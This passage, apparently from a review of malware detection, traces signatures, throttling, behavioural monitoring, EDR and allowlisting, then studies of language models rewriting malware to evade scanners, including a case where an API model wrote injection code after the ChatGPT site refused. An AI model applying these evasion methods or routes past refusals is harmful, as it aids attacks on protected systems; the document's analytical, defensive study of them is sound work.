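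Content signatures can also describe the flaw instead of the attack. *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) defines a vulnerability signature as one that matches every input that can exploit a given flaw, even if a polymorphic or metamorphic worm sends it. For Slammer, Singh and colleagues approximate this by matching any message longer than 100 bytes sent to the vulnerable database software's network port. Rewriting the worm would not evade this rule, because the message has to be that long to cause the error. But such a simple rule also blocks legitimate messages longer than 100 bytes. Defenders must know about the flaw first, and they need a different signature for each flaw.

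### Limiting connections whatever the code looks like

A network can also detect worms without reading any content. *Detecting Early Worm Propagation through Packet Matching* (Chen and Heidemann, 2004) describes a system for routers that compares the port numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. A machine infected by Slammer, for example, received a message on one port and then contacted the same port on many other machines. Changing the worm's code does not change this pattern. But some legitimate programs behave similarly, such as mail servers, which receive and forward messages on the same port.

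In 2002, Williamson, a researcher at HP Laboratories in Bristol, proposed a method that did not need to identify the worm. His virus throttle limits how quickly a computer may open connections to machines it has not recently contacted. People usually return to the same few servers, so they seldom notice the limit, but it slows a scanning worm, which constantly contacts new addresses.

According to Moore and colleagues, the throttle could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every machine used it, without unduly disturbing most legitimate traffic, but the worm would still spread exponentially. In their model, a tenfold slowdown makes Code-Red infections double every 2.3 hours instead of every 14 minutes. Starting from a single machine, the worm would infect half of all vulnerable machines in about 42 hours instead of about four.

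Slowing a worm can also end an outbreak if people disconnect infected machines in the meantime. A Code-Red server that stayed online for 200 minutes would infect about 10 others. With the throttle, it would infect only one, which is the threshold between growth and decline. If owners disconnected infected servers after 100 minutes, the worm would die out, even if its code mutated.

The benefit shrinks quickly when some machines have no throttle, because those machines cause most of the new infections. If half the machines had a throttle, the number of Code-Red infections would still double about every 25 minutes.

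As with the alarm threshold Cohen had suggested, a worm can stay below the limit by spreading slowly. This delays a worm much less if it already has a list of vulnerable machines. If every connection reached a vulnerable machine, one connection per minute from each infected machine would infect half of Code-Red's potential victims in about 13 minutes. The throttle limits connection attempts, so it works best against worms whose attempts mostly miss vulnerable machines.

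Slow worms were a problem for EarlyBird too. It cleared its counts of repeated strings every 60 seconds, so it could not detect a worm that appeared less often than that. Singh and colleagues suggested supplementing it with programs that monitor behaviour on individual machines, and with honeypots, which are idle computers deliberately left vulnerable and watched for intruders. A honeypot is unlikely to receive any particular probe, but a slow worm has to keep probing for a long time, and a single probe that reaches a honeypot is enough to reveal it.

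## Mass repacking and the move to behavioural detection, 1996 to 2022

Probing random addresses exposed scanning worms such as Code-Red. The Storm Worm, which had become one of the main sources of spam by 2007, spread instead through emails about greeting cards or videos, relying on people to click a link and run the program they downloaded. Infected machines joined a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one group's control, and sent more emails. Because each victim downloaded the program separately, Storm's operators could change the file whenever they liked.

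### Repacking on the server

The operators used a packer, a program that compresses or encrypts another program and adds a routine to restore it at start-up. Many legitimate companies also pack their software. Mathur and Kapoor (2007), in *Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables*, analysed Storm's packer, which the industry called Tibs. The packer produced polymorphic files with varying decryptors, but its engine stayed on the server, so defenders had to infer the engine's rules from the finished files. Yetiser had been able to analyse the Mutation Engine itself because every virus that used it carried a copy.

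Mathur and Kapoor, who worked at the antivirus company McAfee, collected files from the servers over time and found that different parts changed at different rates.

| Interval | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | the encryption key | the decryptor, apart from the key |
| A couple of days | the decryptor's instructions | the decryption method |
| A week to over a month | the decryption method | the general sequence of steps |

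Some accounts put the interval between new Storm Worm files at about 15 minutes, while Schneier's *The Storm Worm* (2007) gives about 30. Dark Reading's *Storm Darkens Christmas, Takes Aim at New Year's* reports that the security company Prevx saw 166 repacked versions in ten hours, or about one every three and a half minutes. Even at 15 minutes, a laboratory that took six hours to analyse a file and distribute its hash would be 24 files behind.

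A signature for the decryptor lasted longer, but only a day or two. Emulation had solved the same problem in the 1990s, but Tibs used instructions that some emulators did not support. It also called obscure Windows functions and used the resulting error codes in its decryption, so an emulator that returned the wrong code would decrypt the file incorrectly. The operators could also edit the malware inside the package, so even the decrypted body did not stay constant for long.

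Mathur and Kapoor ran 26 signature-based scanners on 60 samples collected over about a month, testing each sample as soon as they had downloaded it. Signatures that identified the malware accurately produced few detections compared with heuristics, and no product identified every sample accurately. The test was small and covered one family, but its timing was realistic because victims also encountered each file when it was new. Mathur and Kapoor suggest that heuristics could use features such as file size and the number and names of a file's sections, but warn that this may also flag clean files.

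They could not tell how much of the repacking was automatic. At a minimum, they wanted a signature to catch everything the automatic part produced, so that the signature would fail only when a person changed something.

Storm had shrunk by the middle of 2008, and its activity stopped on 21 September, when its operators' rented servers went offline. Repacking the program could not make up for the loss of those servers.

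### Counting files and counting programs

The number of known samples had already begun to climb before Storm. Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues (2005), in *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, cite Symantec's counts of new viruses and worms for each half-year:

| Period | New viruses and worms |
|---|---|
| January to June 2002 | 445 |
| July to December 2002 | 687 |
| January to June 2003 | 994 |
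| July to December 2003 | 1,702 |
| January to June 2004 | 4,496 |
| July to December 2004 | 7,360 |

This is a sixteenfold increase in two and a half years. Server-side repacking then made such counts hard to interpret. Virus Bulletin's *Storm e-card malware keeps on coming* (August 2007) reported that laboratories had found tens of thousands of unique variants of Storm's program alone.

Verizon (2015) reported in its annual study of data breaches that between 70% and 90% of the malware samples in its data were unique to a single organisation. A sample counted as unique if no other known malware file matched it byte for byte. If one organisation had shared the hashes of all its samples, at most 30% would have been useful to the others. These unique files were usually existing programs that had been repacked, and Verizon stressed that most were neither advanced nor aimed at the victim.

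Verizon also found that about 20 families accounted for some 70% of all malware activity in 2014. Seven families had accounted for the same share in 2005. Defenders therefore faced millions of files but far fewer programs. Verizon concluded that "signatures alone are dead", while noting that antivirus products still quarantined malware every day. Its data covered only malware that some product had caught, so both figures omit anything that evaded them all.

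### Matching what instructions do

If a family's files differ but do the same thing, a scanner could look for what the code does. Christodorescu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who disguises a program has to preserve at least the behaviour he needs. They proposed a detector that compares code with templates of malicious behaviour, taking into account what each instruction does.

A template for a decryptor might require a loop that reads a value from one place in memory, changes it, writes it to another place and moves to the next byte. The template does not specify which registers the code uses or how it performs each step. "Add 1" and "add 2, subtract 1" both count as moving to the next byte, and junk instructions do not affect the match if they leave the relevant values unchanged. A byte signature would need a separate pattern for each version.

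Harmless packed programs contain similar loops, so a decryptor template alone would cause false positives. Analysts also have to write a template for each kind of behaviour. The detector must still work out what every instruction does by examining the file. Moser and colleagues attacked this step in 2007, using constants that are hard to calculate without running the program.

### Forrest's record of normal behaviour

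In the 1990s, Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, and her colleagues recorded how a legitimate program normally behaves and looked for departures from it, rather than trying to describe malware. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) compares this method to the way an immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones.

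They recorded system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A program cannot do much damage without them. The method ignores the details of each call, such as the name of the file, and notes only which calls tend to follow one another. In the paper's example, a program normally makes these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

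For each call, the method records which calls come one, two and three places later:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Now suppose the program makes "open" as its fourth call instead of the second "mmap". Four pairs no longer fit the table. For instance, "open" now directly follows another "open", which never happened before. A sequence of L calls, checked k places ahead, contains

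k × (L − (k + 1)/2)

pairs. With L = 8 and k = 3 that makes 18, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

The main test used sendmail, a program that handles email on Unix systems. Forrest and colleagues sent it 112 messages designed to cover as many normal situations as possible, and it made over 1.5 million system calls. Almost all the patterns appeared within the first 3,000 calls. The finished table had about 1,500 entries, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

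They then ran several attacks and compared the calls with the table. These are the results for sequences of six calls. The printing attack targeted another program, lpr, which had its own table.

| Activity | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Attack that adds text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack through the system log, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack through lpr | 1.4% |
| Attack through an old mail address | 0.3% |
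| Two attacks that failed on a patched system | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Emails forwarded in a circle by mistake | 1.8% |

Every attack left a trace, although the table contained no information about them. But the forwarding mistake produced a higher rate than three of the successful attacks, including one of the runs through the system log. A threshold low enough to catch those attacks would also have flagged the mistake. An administrator would want to know about the mistake but should not treat it as a break-in.

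The rates are low partly because they cover the whole run. The attack through the old mail address caused 24 mismatches among roughly 8,000 comparisons. If all 24 fell within 100 consecutive comparisons, the rate in that stretch would be 24%. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008), a review of the later research, confirms that mismatches during attacks usually clustered, which made them easy to see.

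The 1996 test could not measure false positives, because the researchers kept adding normal messages to the table until nothing normal caused a mismatch. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) therefore also recorded programs in everyday use and examined the false alarms. According to the 2008 review, only 29% of the sequences recorded for lpr at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also occurred at the University of New Mexico. Real use varies between sites, so each would have to record its own table. A change in how people used the program could also cause new alarms.

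The group later built pH, a system that delayed a program's system calls for longer the more unusual calls the program had recently made. It could do this without classifying the behaviour as an attack. As with Williamson's limit on new network connections, a false alarm causes a short delay instead of blocking the program. Sana Security sold a product that used system-call monitoring to protect servers.

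### Attacks that look normal

Malware can evade behavioural detection by changing what it does, though not by changing only its bytes. Wagner and Soto showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* that an attacker can disguise an intrusion as normal activity, and defeated a working detector in an experiment. The attacker embeds the necessary system calls in a longer sequence that the monitored program might make anyway, and fills the gaps with calls that have no effect.

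The 2008 review describes limits to this kind of mimicry. The attacker must be able to insert his own code into the program and must keep up the disguise for as long as he uses it. He must also know what is normal on that machine, so differences between sites make mimicry harder, though they also make false alarms harder to avoid. The review was written by the detection method's inventors, who had an interest in defending it. In *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (2006), Inoue and Somayaji, who had the same interest, argued that researchers paid too much attention to mimicry and that false positives and the range of attacks covered mattered as much.

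In 1996, Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who logged in with somebody else's password, because the monitored programs would then behave normally. They also expected it to miss attacks that exploit the brief delay between a program creating a file and restricting access to it, but the 2008 review lists such attacks among those that researchers later detected.

### Sandboxes, reputation and classifiers

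Security companies combined several methods to judge files that matched no signature. One was to run the file in a sandbox, an isolated and usually virtual computer, and record what it did. Unlike the emulators of the 1990s, a sandbox runs a complete operating system, so it can record a program contacting a server or changing settings long after the program has decrypted itself. Two Storm files with different decryptors would still join the same botnet, and a sandbox could record that shared behaviour.

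A company that receives 100,000 attachments a day and runs each in a sandbox for five minutes needs about 350 virtual computers working around the clock. Malware can also detect signs of a sandbox and do nothing suspicious, or wait until the observation ends. Companies can make a sandbox look more like an office computer and run files for longer, but a program that waits for a particular date or a command from its operator may still appear harmless.

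In a cloud reputation system, a scanner that finds an unfamiliar file sends its hash to the antivirus company's server, which checks how many customers have the file, when it first appeared, where it came from and whether a known publisher signed it. A word processor might be years old and present on ten million machines, while a freshly repacked Storm file would be minutes old and present on only a handful. Repacking hides the program's identity but makes the file rare, which is itself grounds for suspicion.

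But new and rare files are often harmless. A small developer's latest release has no history, and neither does a tool a company wrote for its own use. Blocking every such file blocks legitimate work, but if the scanner only shows a warning, users may get used to dismissing it. Attackers can also steal a trusted publisher's signing key or break into a program that already has a good reputation.

Machine-learning classifiers learn from large collections of files that analysts have labelled harmful or harmless. They convert each file into numbers that describe features such as its size and the functions it uses, then calculate a score. Wong and Stamp's model of instruction order was an early version of the idea. A classifier can recognise a file it has never seen if the file resembles earlier malware. However, it has the same trade-off as a signature with wildcards, because a lower score threshold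 catches more malware but also flags more harmless files.

A classifier's average detection rate can also overstate the protection it gives. Suppose it catches 95% of repacked files, and an attacker has a copy of the scanner. He can test files in private, and would need 20 attempts on average to find one that the classifier misses. He then sends only that file, which evades the same classifier on every customer's machine until the company updates the product. Running the classifier on the company's own server, or adding a second method that the attacker cannot test, makes this attack harder.

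### Watching whole computers, and the false alarms

All these methods assess a file before or shortly after it starts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) continues monitoring the computer after that. A small program on each computer records events such as programs starting, files changing and network connections, and sends them to a central server. Rules and statistical models flag suspicious combinations of events, such as a word processor starting a command line that then downloads a file. Analysts can also review the stored events to see how an intruder got in.

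EDR can also contain an attack. If an analyst decides that a computer is infected, EDR can cut all of that computer's network connections except the one to the security team. The malware then cannot spread to other machines, whatever its code looks like, though it may still damage files on the infected computer.

The difficulty is the number of events. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers that each start 1,000 processes a day, and a rule wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones. That gives

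10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 false alarms a day

If an intruder starts ten processes on the same day and the rule catches nine, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the rule correctly classifies 99.99% of harmless processes. At ten minutes per alarm, the false alarms alone would keep 21 analysts busy for eight hours a day.

To get down to ten false alarms a day, the rule could flag only one harmless process in a million. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this standard, a tester would have to run it on about three million harmless processes without a false alarm. If an alarm required two rules to agree, and each wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless processes independently of the other, there would be one false alarm every ten days. In practice, the errors may not be independent, because an administrator's unusual but legitimate script might trigger both rules.

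False alarms also limit how much a company can automate its response. If the system isolated a computer after every alarm in this example, it could cut off up to a tenth of the company's machines each day. But an attack that spreads within minutes may leave an analyst no time to review the alarm, so companies have to decide which alarms are reliable enough for automatic isolation.

Attackers can make analysts' work harder by using tools already on the computer. Windows includes programs for running scripts, copying files and controlling other machines, and administrators use them every day. An intruder with a stolen password can use them too, without bringing any malware that a scanner could recognise. An analyst then has to judge whether the user had a reason to run a particular command on that machine at that time.

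### Approving programs instead of banning them

Allowlisting identifies approved programs instead of malware, and the computer refuses to run anything else. Even a small change to a file changes its hash, which makes hashes a fragile way to recognise malware but a strong way to recognise approved software. A mutation engine can turn one unapproved file into a million variants, but none of them will be on the approved list. The defender doesn't need a sample of the malware, so the first computer attacked has the same protection as later ones.

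Allowlists need upkeep because every legitimate update also changes a program's hash. If a company uses 2,000 programs and each publisher issues one update a month, someone has to approve about 65 new versions a day. Companies can reduce this work by approving everything with a particular publisher's digital signature, but then they trust all of that publisher's programs, including any with known flaws. They can also approve everything in a folder that ordinary users cannot change, but then they trust everyone who can write to that folder. Allowlisting suits cash machines and factory computers, which run the same few programs for years, better than it suits software developers, who create new programs all day.

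Scripts are a second weakness. Cohen's point about BASIC interpreters also applies to the script programs in Windows and to macros, which are small programs inside text documents or spreadsheets. The computer treats the interpreter as an approved program and the script as only a file that it reads. An administrator can extend the list to scripts or restrict what scripts may do, but many companies depend on scripts that change often.

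Approved programs can also have flaws. Code-Red ran in the memory of a web server that its owner had good reason to approve. Allowlisting would not have stopped it, because it did not need to start a new program from disk. Forrest's method covers some of this gap by monitoring approved programs for behaviour they have not shown before.

### Bianco's Pyramid of Pain

In March 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked the features by which defenders recognise an attacker, according to how much trouble it causes him if they block each one. Bianco (2013), in *The Pyramid of Pain*, was responding to a report on a hacking group that included detailed technical information about its tools. Most of the discussion he saw concerned the list of domain names, which the group could replace easily. His ranking runs from the cheapest to the most expensive to change:

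| What defenders block | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| Hashes | change any part of the file |
| Internet addresses | switch to another machine or an anonymising service |
| Domain names | register and host a new name, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Traces on the network or computer, such as an odd program name in web requests | find out what gave the tool away and adjust it |
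| Tools | find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | learn a new way of working |

Tactics, techniques and procedures are the methods an attacker uses, regardless of the tools. One of Bianco's examples is reusing stolen login data to reach other machines. A defender can detect this in computer logs without knowing which program the attacker used.

Bianco based the ranking on his experience and does not measure the effort attackers need at each level. Storm shows how much automation can reduce that effort at the bottom levels. Its operators repacked files several times an hour and, according to Schneier, hid their control servers behind constantly changing network addresses. An attacker who could automate the writing of new tools would reduce the effort at the fifth level too. Blocking attackers' methods can also disrupt legitimate work, since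 administrators may use the same methods. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes later work on Bianco's ranking at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The work aims for detection that is both accurate and hard to evade.

Bianco placed antivirus and YARA signatures on the fifth level, above hashes and domain names, if they still match after moderate changes to a file. He ranked them there because they can force an attacker to replace a tool.

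Signatures also reduce the number of files that slower methods must examine. Suppose the company in the example, which receives 100,000 attachments a day, can classify 99% of them within seconds using hashes, signatures and a list of known harmless files. The sandbox then has to run only 1,000 files a day, which requires four virtual computers instead of 350.

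## Language models as mutation engines: claims and laboratory tests, 2023 to 2026

The Storm Worm's operators could repack their program every few minutes, but a person had to write the packer. In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Shimony and Tsarfati (2023) of the security company CyberArk argued in *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware* that a language model could do this work. They claimed that malware built this way could "easily evade security products".

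### CyberArk's demonstration

Shimony and Tsarfati asked for a function that inserts code into another running program, a common step in malware. The ChatGPT website refused at first, but OpenAI's programming interface, through which other software sends requests, did not. Shimony and Tsarfati could not explain the difference, but their published code contacts a model named text-davinci-003 instead of the ChatGPT website, which may be the reason.

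They then had the model rewrite the function and listed two versions that differed in three steps. In the printed version, the code to be inserted was only a placeholder that did nothing. From this they sketched a new malware design. The program on the victim's machine would contain a Python interpreter but no clearly malicious code, and it would regularly request new parts from the model as text. Since the model could not check whether its code worked, a server controlled by the attacker would have to test each part first.

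Shimony and Tsarfati reported no test of this design against any security product, but the trade press treated its ability to evade detection as a finding. ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* reported that the malware went undetected by "most anti-malware products". It also mentioned that CyberArk's experts had needed weeks to build the prototype. That is hard to reconcile with the abstract of HITB's *ChatGPT* (2023), a talk announced for April 2023, which claimed that ChatGPT eliminates the high cost of developing polymorphic malware.

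Marcus Hutchins, the malware researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, rejected CyberArk's claims in *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (MalwareTech, 2023). He wrote that the published example did not work, and that ChatGPT lost track when several components had to fit together. He added that the scheme would fail if OpenAI noticed and blocked the requests, and that criminals could already buy better "crypting services", which disguise malware for a fee. He also argued that polymorphism no longer mattered because modern security products rely on emulation, sandboxes and behavioural detection. This last point is only partly true, since polymorphic decryptors with long loops sometimes outlasted the emulators of the 1990s.

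Hutchins also objected to the word "polymorphic", because the malware relied on an outside service instead of rewriting itself. *Metamorphism* (2026) draws the usual distinction between polymorphic and metamorphic code. Code that a model writes afresh each time is closer to metamorphic by that distinction, because it has no constant body, although its engine stays on another computer.

### BlackMamba and SentinelOne's reply

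In March 2023 researchers at HYAS Labs presented BlackMamba, a program that recorded a user's keystrokes. Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) reported that BlackMamba could evade the latest automated detection. The program file itself was harmless. When it ran, it contacted OpenAI, received newly written code for recording keystrokes, and executed that code in memory without saving it to disk. Its creators hoped that security products would trust the connection to OpenAI and fail to recognise code that was different every time.

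SentinelOne, which sells endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, replied in *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* that all of this was familiar. The company pointed out that attackers had long hidden their traffic in trusted services such as Dropbox and Amazon's cloud. Malware that exists only in memory was not new either, and EDR products could observe what it did there.

In a test shown in a video dated 16 March, SentinelOne (2023) had ChatGPT write a keystroke recorder that also deleted Windows backup snapshots. The presenters copied the code into a script by hand and packaged it as a program, which SentinelOne's product detected and stopped.

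This test is weak evidence against BlackMamba. The presenters obtained the code beforehand, so their program did not have to fetch anything from a model while it ran, and fetching code that way was the main idea of the original. Deleting backups is also conspicuous, and a keystroke recorder does not need to do it. The test covered only one program and one product, chosen by the vendor. It does show that malicious code from a language model can trigger an alarm like any other code.

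### Unit 42's rewritten web scripts

Early demonstrations used a model to write new malware. By December 2024, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found it more practical to have a model rewrite existing malware. Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* describes a test on malicious web-page scripts written in JavaScript. The team had a model rewrite each script in several rounds, discarded versions that behaved differently from the original, and kept those that its own machine-learning detector scored as least suspicious.

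The detector's verdict changed from malicious to harmless in 88% of a few hundred cases. But the system consulted that same detector at every step, so the figure applies to an attacker who can test files on the victim's scanner without limit.

One example suggests the result may carry over to other scanners. Unit 42 uploaded a password-stealing script to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products at once, and 13 of them flagged it. None flagged the rewritten version, even after four days. Unit 42 also reports large reductions in detections for other samples but gives no average.

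Attackers had been using automatic tools to disguise JavaScript for years. These tools make predictable changes that leave the code looking unusually random, so defenders can recognise their output. The model's versions were much closer to the original scripts in how random they looked, and they resembled code a programmer might have written.

Unit 42 then used the method for defence. It took malicious scripts from 2021 and earlier, had a model produce 10,000 rewritten versions, and added these to the detector's training data. The retrained detector caught 10% more of the real malicious scripts that appeared from 2022 onwards. Unit 42 did not say how the retraining affected false positives. It later examined web pages that assemble a malicious script from a model's answers only once the page is opened. Because these pages contain no finished script to scan in advance, Unit 42 recommended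 observing behaviour in the browser.

### LLMalMorph and ten Windows programs

*LLMalMorph* (2025) reports a test on larger programs, using the source code of ten pieces of Windows malware that ranged from a 230-line virus to ransomware of about 8,000 lines. A model rewrote the code one function at a time. After each function, the researchers compiled the program and counted the result as a new variant.

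This produced 618 variants, but they are not independent. A variant with five rewritten functions contains the same new code as the one with four, plus one more rewritten function. The team gave the model six kinds of rewriting instruction, so there were about ten variants in each series.

The table shows the share of VirusTotal products that flagged each program, for seven of the ten samples. The last column shows how many of the less-detected variants still behaved like the original.

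| Sample | Original flagged by | Variants flagged by, on average | Drop in percentage points | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72.0% | 40.7% | 31.3 | 75% |
| RansomWar | 65.7% | 50.3% | 15.5 | 56% |
| HiddenVNC | 76.5% | 64.7% | 11.8 | 75% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 72.2% | 10.8 | 67% |
| Fungus | 73.6% | 63.2% | 10.5 | 31% |
| Conti | 65.3% | 63.7% | 1.6 | 20% |
| Babuk | 71.8% | 70.3% | 1.4 | 30% |

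The researchers summarise the drop in detection as 31 percentage points for a simple sample, Exeinfector, and 10 to 15 points for three more complex ones, though four samples in the table fall roughly in that range. Of the 618 variants, 449 (73%) were flagged by fewer products than their originals.

Most of the scanners still recognised most of the malware. For example, almost three in four flagged the average variant of Dexter. One kind of rewriting even raised the detection rate for Exeinfector on a second service, Hybrid Analysis, from 27% to 41%. The researchers suspect that the model had added a well-known anti-analysis trick, which scanners flag as suspicious in itself.

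Some variants may also have escaped detection because they no longer did the same thing. To check this, the team ran the less-detected variants in a sandbox and compared their requests to Windows with those of the original. They counted the behaviour as preserved if at least 96% of the original sequence still occurred in order. The share of variants that met this standard ranged from 20% for Conti to 86% for RedPetya, a sample that the table omits. The unweighted average over all ten samples is about 52%. If that average applied to all 449 less-detected variants, only about 230 would be useful to an attacker.

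A researcher with experience in this field also had to repair the new code by hand when it did not compile. The repairs took 13.67 hours, or about 80 seconds per variant. At that rate, an attacker could make ten variants with little work, but would need staff around the clock to produce a new file every few minutes.

The researchers also claim success rates of up to 91% against a machine-learning classifier. They tried three classifiers, but only one recognised any of the ten originals, and it recognised four. Testing those four with six kinds of instruction gave 24 combinations. The 91% came from the best combination, and in 15 of the 24 no variant got past the classifier.

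The team also tried Malguise, an existing tool that modifies finished programs without a language model, on four of the same samples. VirusTotal's products flagged the Malguise versions at rates between 62% and 78%, and the language model's variants at average rates between 63% and 72%. The researchers call the improvement marginal. The comparison is rough because Malguise produced only one variant of each sample, designed to evade a different detector.

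### Two hundred programs from Claude Opus 4.6

Scanner results show whether a variant evades current signatures, but not how much variants differ from one another. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues set out to measure those differences in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (May 2026), which reports on 200 versions of a data-stealing program that Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, wrote in Lua.

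Each version had four parts. The first found certain files, the second encrypted them, the third sent them to a server, and the fourth ran the other three in order. The files were dummies, and the server was on the researchers' own machine. The model also wrote tests for the first three parts, while an ordinary program tested the complete version. Code that failed went back to the model for repair, so the final set contains only versions that worked.

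Hortea and colleagues compared two conditions. In the first, they gave the model the same task description 100 times without asking for variety. In the second, they told it to vary the code and showed it a record of the versions it had already written.

They measured structural distance by turning each program into a tree, in which every operation branches into the things it operates on. The distance between two programs is

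edits needed to turn one tree into the other ÷ number of nodes in the larger tree

For example, "x = 2 + 3" makes a tree with five nodes: the equals sign, x, the plus sign, 2 and 3. Turning it into "x = 5" means replacing the plus sign with 5 and deleting the 2 and the 3. That takes three edits, so the distance is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, even though both lines give x the same value.

For semantic distance, a model trained on program code converted each program into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. Programs that the model considers similar have arrows pointing in similar directions. The distance between arrows u and v is

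1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The cosine distance between two arrows is 0 if they point in the same direction. For the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The table gives the average distance between versions in each condition.

| Part | Structural, variety not requested | Structural, variety requested | Semantic, not requested | Semantic, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
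| Encrypt | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Send | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Run in order | 0.085 | 0.38 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

For the first three parts, the model varied the structure almost as much without a request as with one. The encryption routines did change with the request, though this isn't visible in the averages. When Hortea and colleagues didn't ask for variety, 89 of 100 routines followed the same classic design. When they asked, only 31 mentioned that design, and they classified all 100 as different from one another. The model had therefore chosen new algorithms as well as new wording. The researchers tested only whether each routine could restore the original file, not whether the encryption was secure.

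Asking the model to be original made the biggest difference to the fourth part. Without that request, the model wrote nearly the same short script every time. When asked, it wrote elaborate and often pointless procedures, such as handling the files in an order derived from Padovan numbers or other obscure sequences.

### Why grouping failed and signatures worked

Antivirus laboratories receive far more files than analysts can read, so they use software to group similar files into families. Hortea and colleagues tried this with a method that forms a group wherever a file has at least two others within a chosen distance, and labels everything else as noise.

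Grouping by structure left most of the versions written with a request for variety ungrouped: 93% of the file-finding parts, 88% of the encryption routines and 90% of the scripts that ran the others. An analyst relying on these groups would see dozens of apparently unrelated programs. But the request was not always the cause, since 91% of the file-finding parts were ungrouped even without it. The sending parts, however, fell into two groups according to how they transmitted the data, with only 2% left ungrouped.

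Semantic distance gave the opposite result. For three of the four parts, all 100 versions written under the request for variety formed a single group. Hortea and colleagues consider this a problem for defenders, because the model that measured similarity could no longer distinguish different algorithms. But the grouping might help a defender who only wants to recognise the malware family. Its usefulness would depend on whether harmless Lua programs that copy or encrypt files fell into the same group, and the experiment did not include any.

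Signatures, by contrast, matched every version. The researchers searched for sequences of up to ten consecutive words or symbols that many versions shared, excluding those made up only of ordinary Lua vocabulary. For the sending part and the script that ran the others, one sequence matched all 100 versions in each condition. The encryption routines needed up to three signatures when the model was not asked for variety and two when it was. The file-finding parts needed up to two when it was asked for variety.

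The abstract mentions only one signature with 100% detection. The two statements are compatible if that signature only has to detect the complete program, because every complete program includes the script that runs the other parts. A scanner that had to recognise each part separately would need the larger number of signatures.

Grouping and signatures gave such different results because grouping used structural distance, which takes the whole program into account, so a few shared lines hardly affect it. A signature needs only one short stretch that never changes. Here that stretch was mainly the names the parts used to refer to one another. If one part loads a file named TEAPOT, that name has to appear in every version, however much the rest varies.

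These names stayed the same because Hortea and colleagues had the model write the parts separately, so they had to specify how the parts would fit together. The model was not allowed to change the names, although the researchers sometimes describe them as something it treats as unchangeable. The result therefore shows that signatures work against varied code with fixed connections, but not that code from language models generally has such connections. The researchers expect programs written in one piece to be harder to detect.

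They also chose the signatures after seeing all 100 versions. An analyst with only one sample would have to guess which strings would recur, although file names that connect the parts would be an obvious choice. They excluded ordinary vocabulary to prevent false positives, but that does not show how often false positives would occur.

Hortea and colleagues did not test commercial antivirus products or behavioural detection. All 200 programs still had to open files, encrypt them and contact a server, so they may have been easy to recognise by their actions.

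### What a variant costs

Hortea and colleagues reported that a working program cost $0.41 when they did not ask the model for variety and $0.73 when they did. Both figures assume Anthropic's discount for text that a customer sends repeatedly. At list price, the costs were $0.44 and $1.16. Variety cost more mainly because the model had to read the record of its earlier versions each time.

The figures cover the 419 and 447 requests in which the model wrote the programs, but not the 326 and 344 requests in which it wrote the tests. An attacker who wanted the same assurance that the code worked would have to pay for both sets of requests, or write the tests once and reuse them.

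Creating a fresh version for each victim would cost a few hundred dollars in an attack on a few hundred companies. Storm's operators once released 166 versions in ten hours, which would have cost about $190 at list price. Versions for 100,000 victims would cost $116,000, whereas a packer could produce as many different files for little more than the cost of running a server.

A model on the attacker's own computer would avoid these fees. Hortea and colleagues tried seven small models, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and asked them to write only the file-finding part. In 19,771 attempts, the five smallest models never produced a working version. The second largest succeeded in 0.5% of its attempts, and the largest in 5.1% (126 of 2,480).

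The largest model's versions had average distances of 0.45 for structure and 0.42 for semantics, higher than those from Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute this to defects such as stray sentences in the code and calls to functions that do not exist. It is not clear how code with such defects passed the functional tests. A high distance alone does not make a model a good mutation engine, because a broken program can differ from a working one more than two working programs differ from each other.

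Hortea and colleagues conclude that small local models are not viable for this purpose, which may be too strong. At a success rate of 5.1%, an attacker would need about 20 attempts on average for each working version, and an automatic test could discard the failures. However, the other three parts, which the researchers did not try, might be harder.

The experiment also leaves a large gap between 1.5 billion parameters and a leading commercial model. *LLMalMorph* used a model in that gap, Codestral, which has 22 billion parameters. Anyone can download it, and it ran on a single graphics card. It rewrote real malware well enough to reduce detection, but a person had to repair some of its code.

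### Language models compared with older engines

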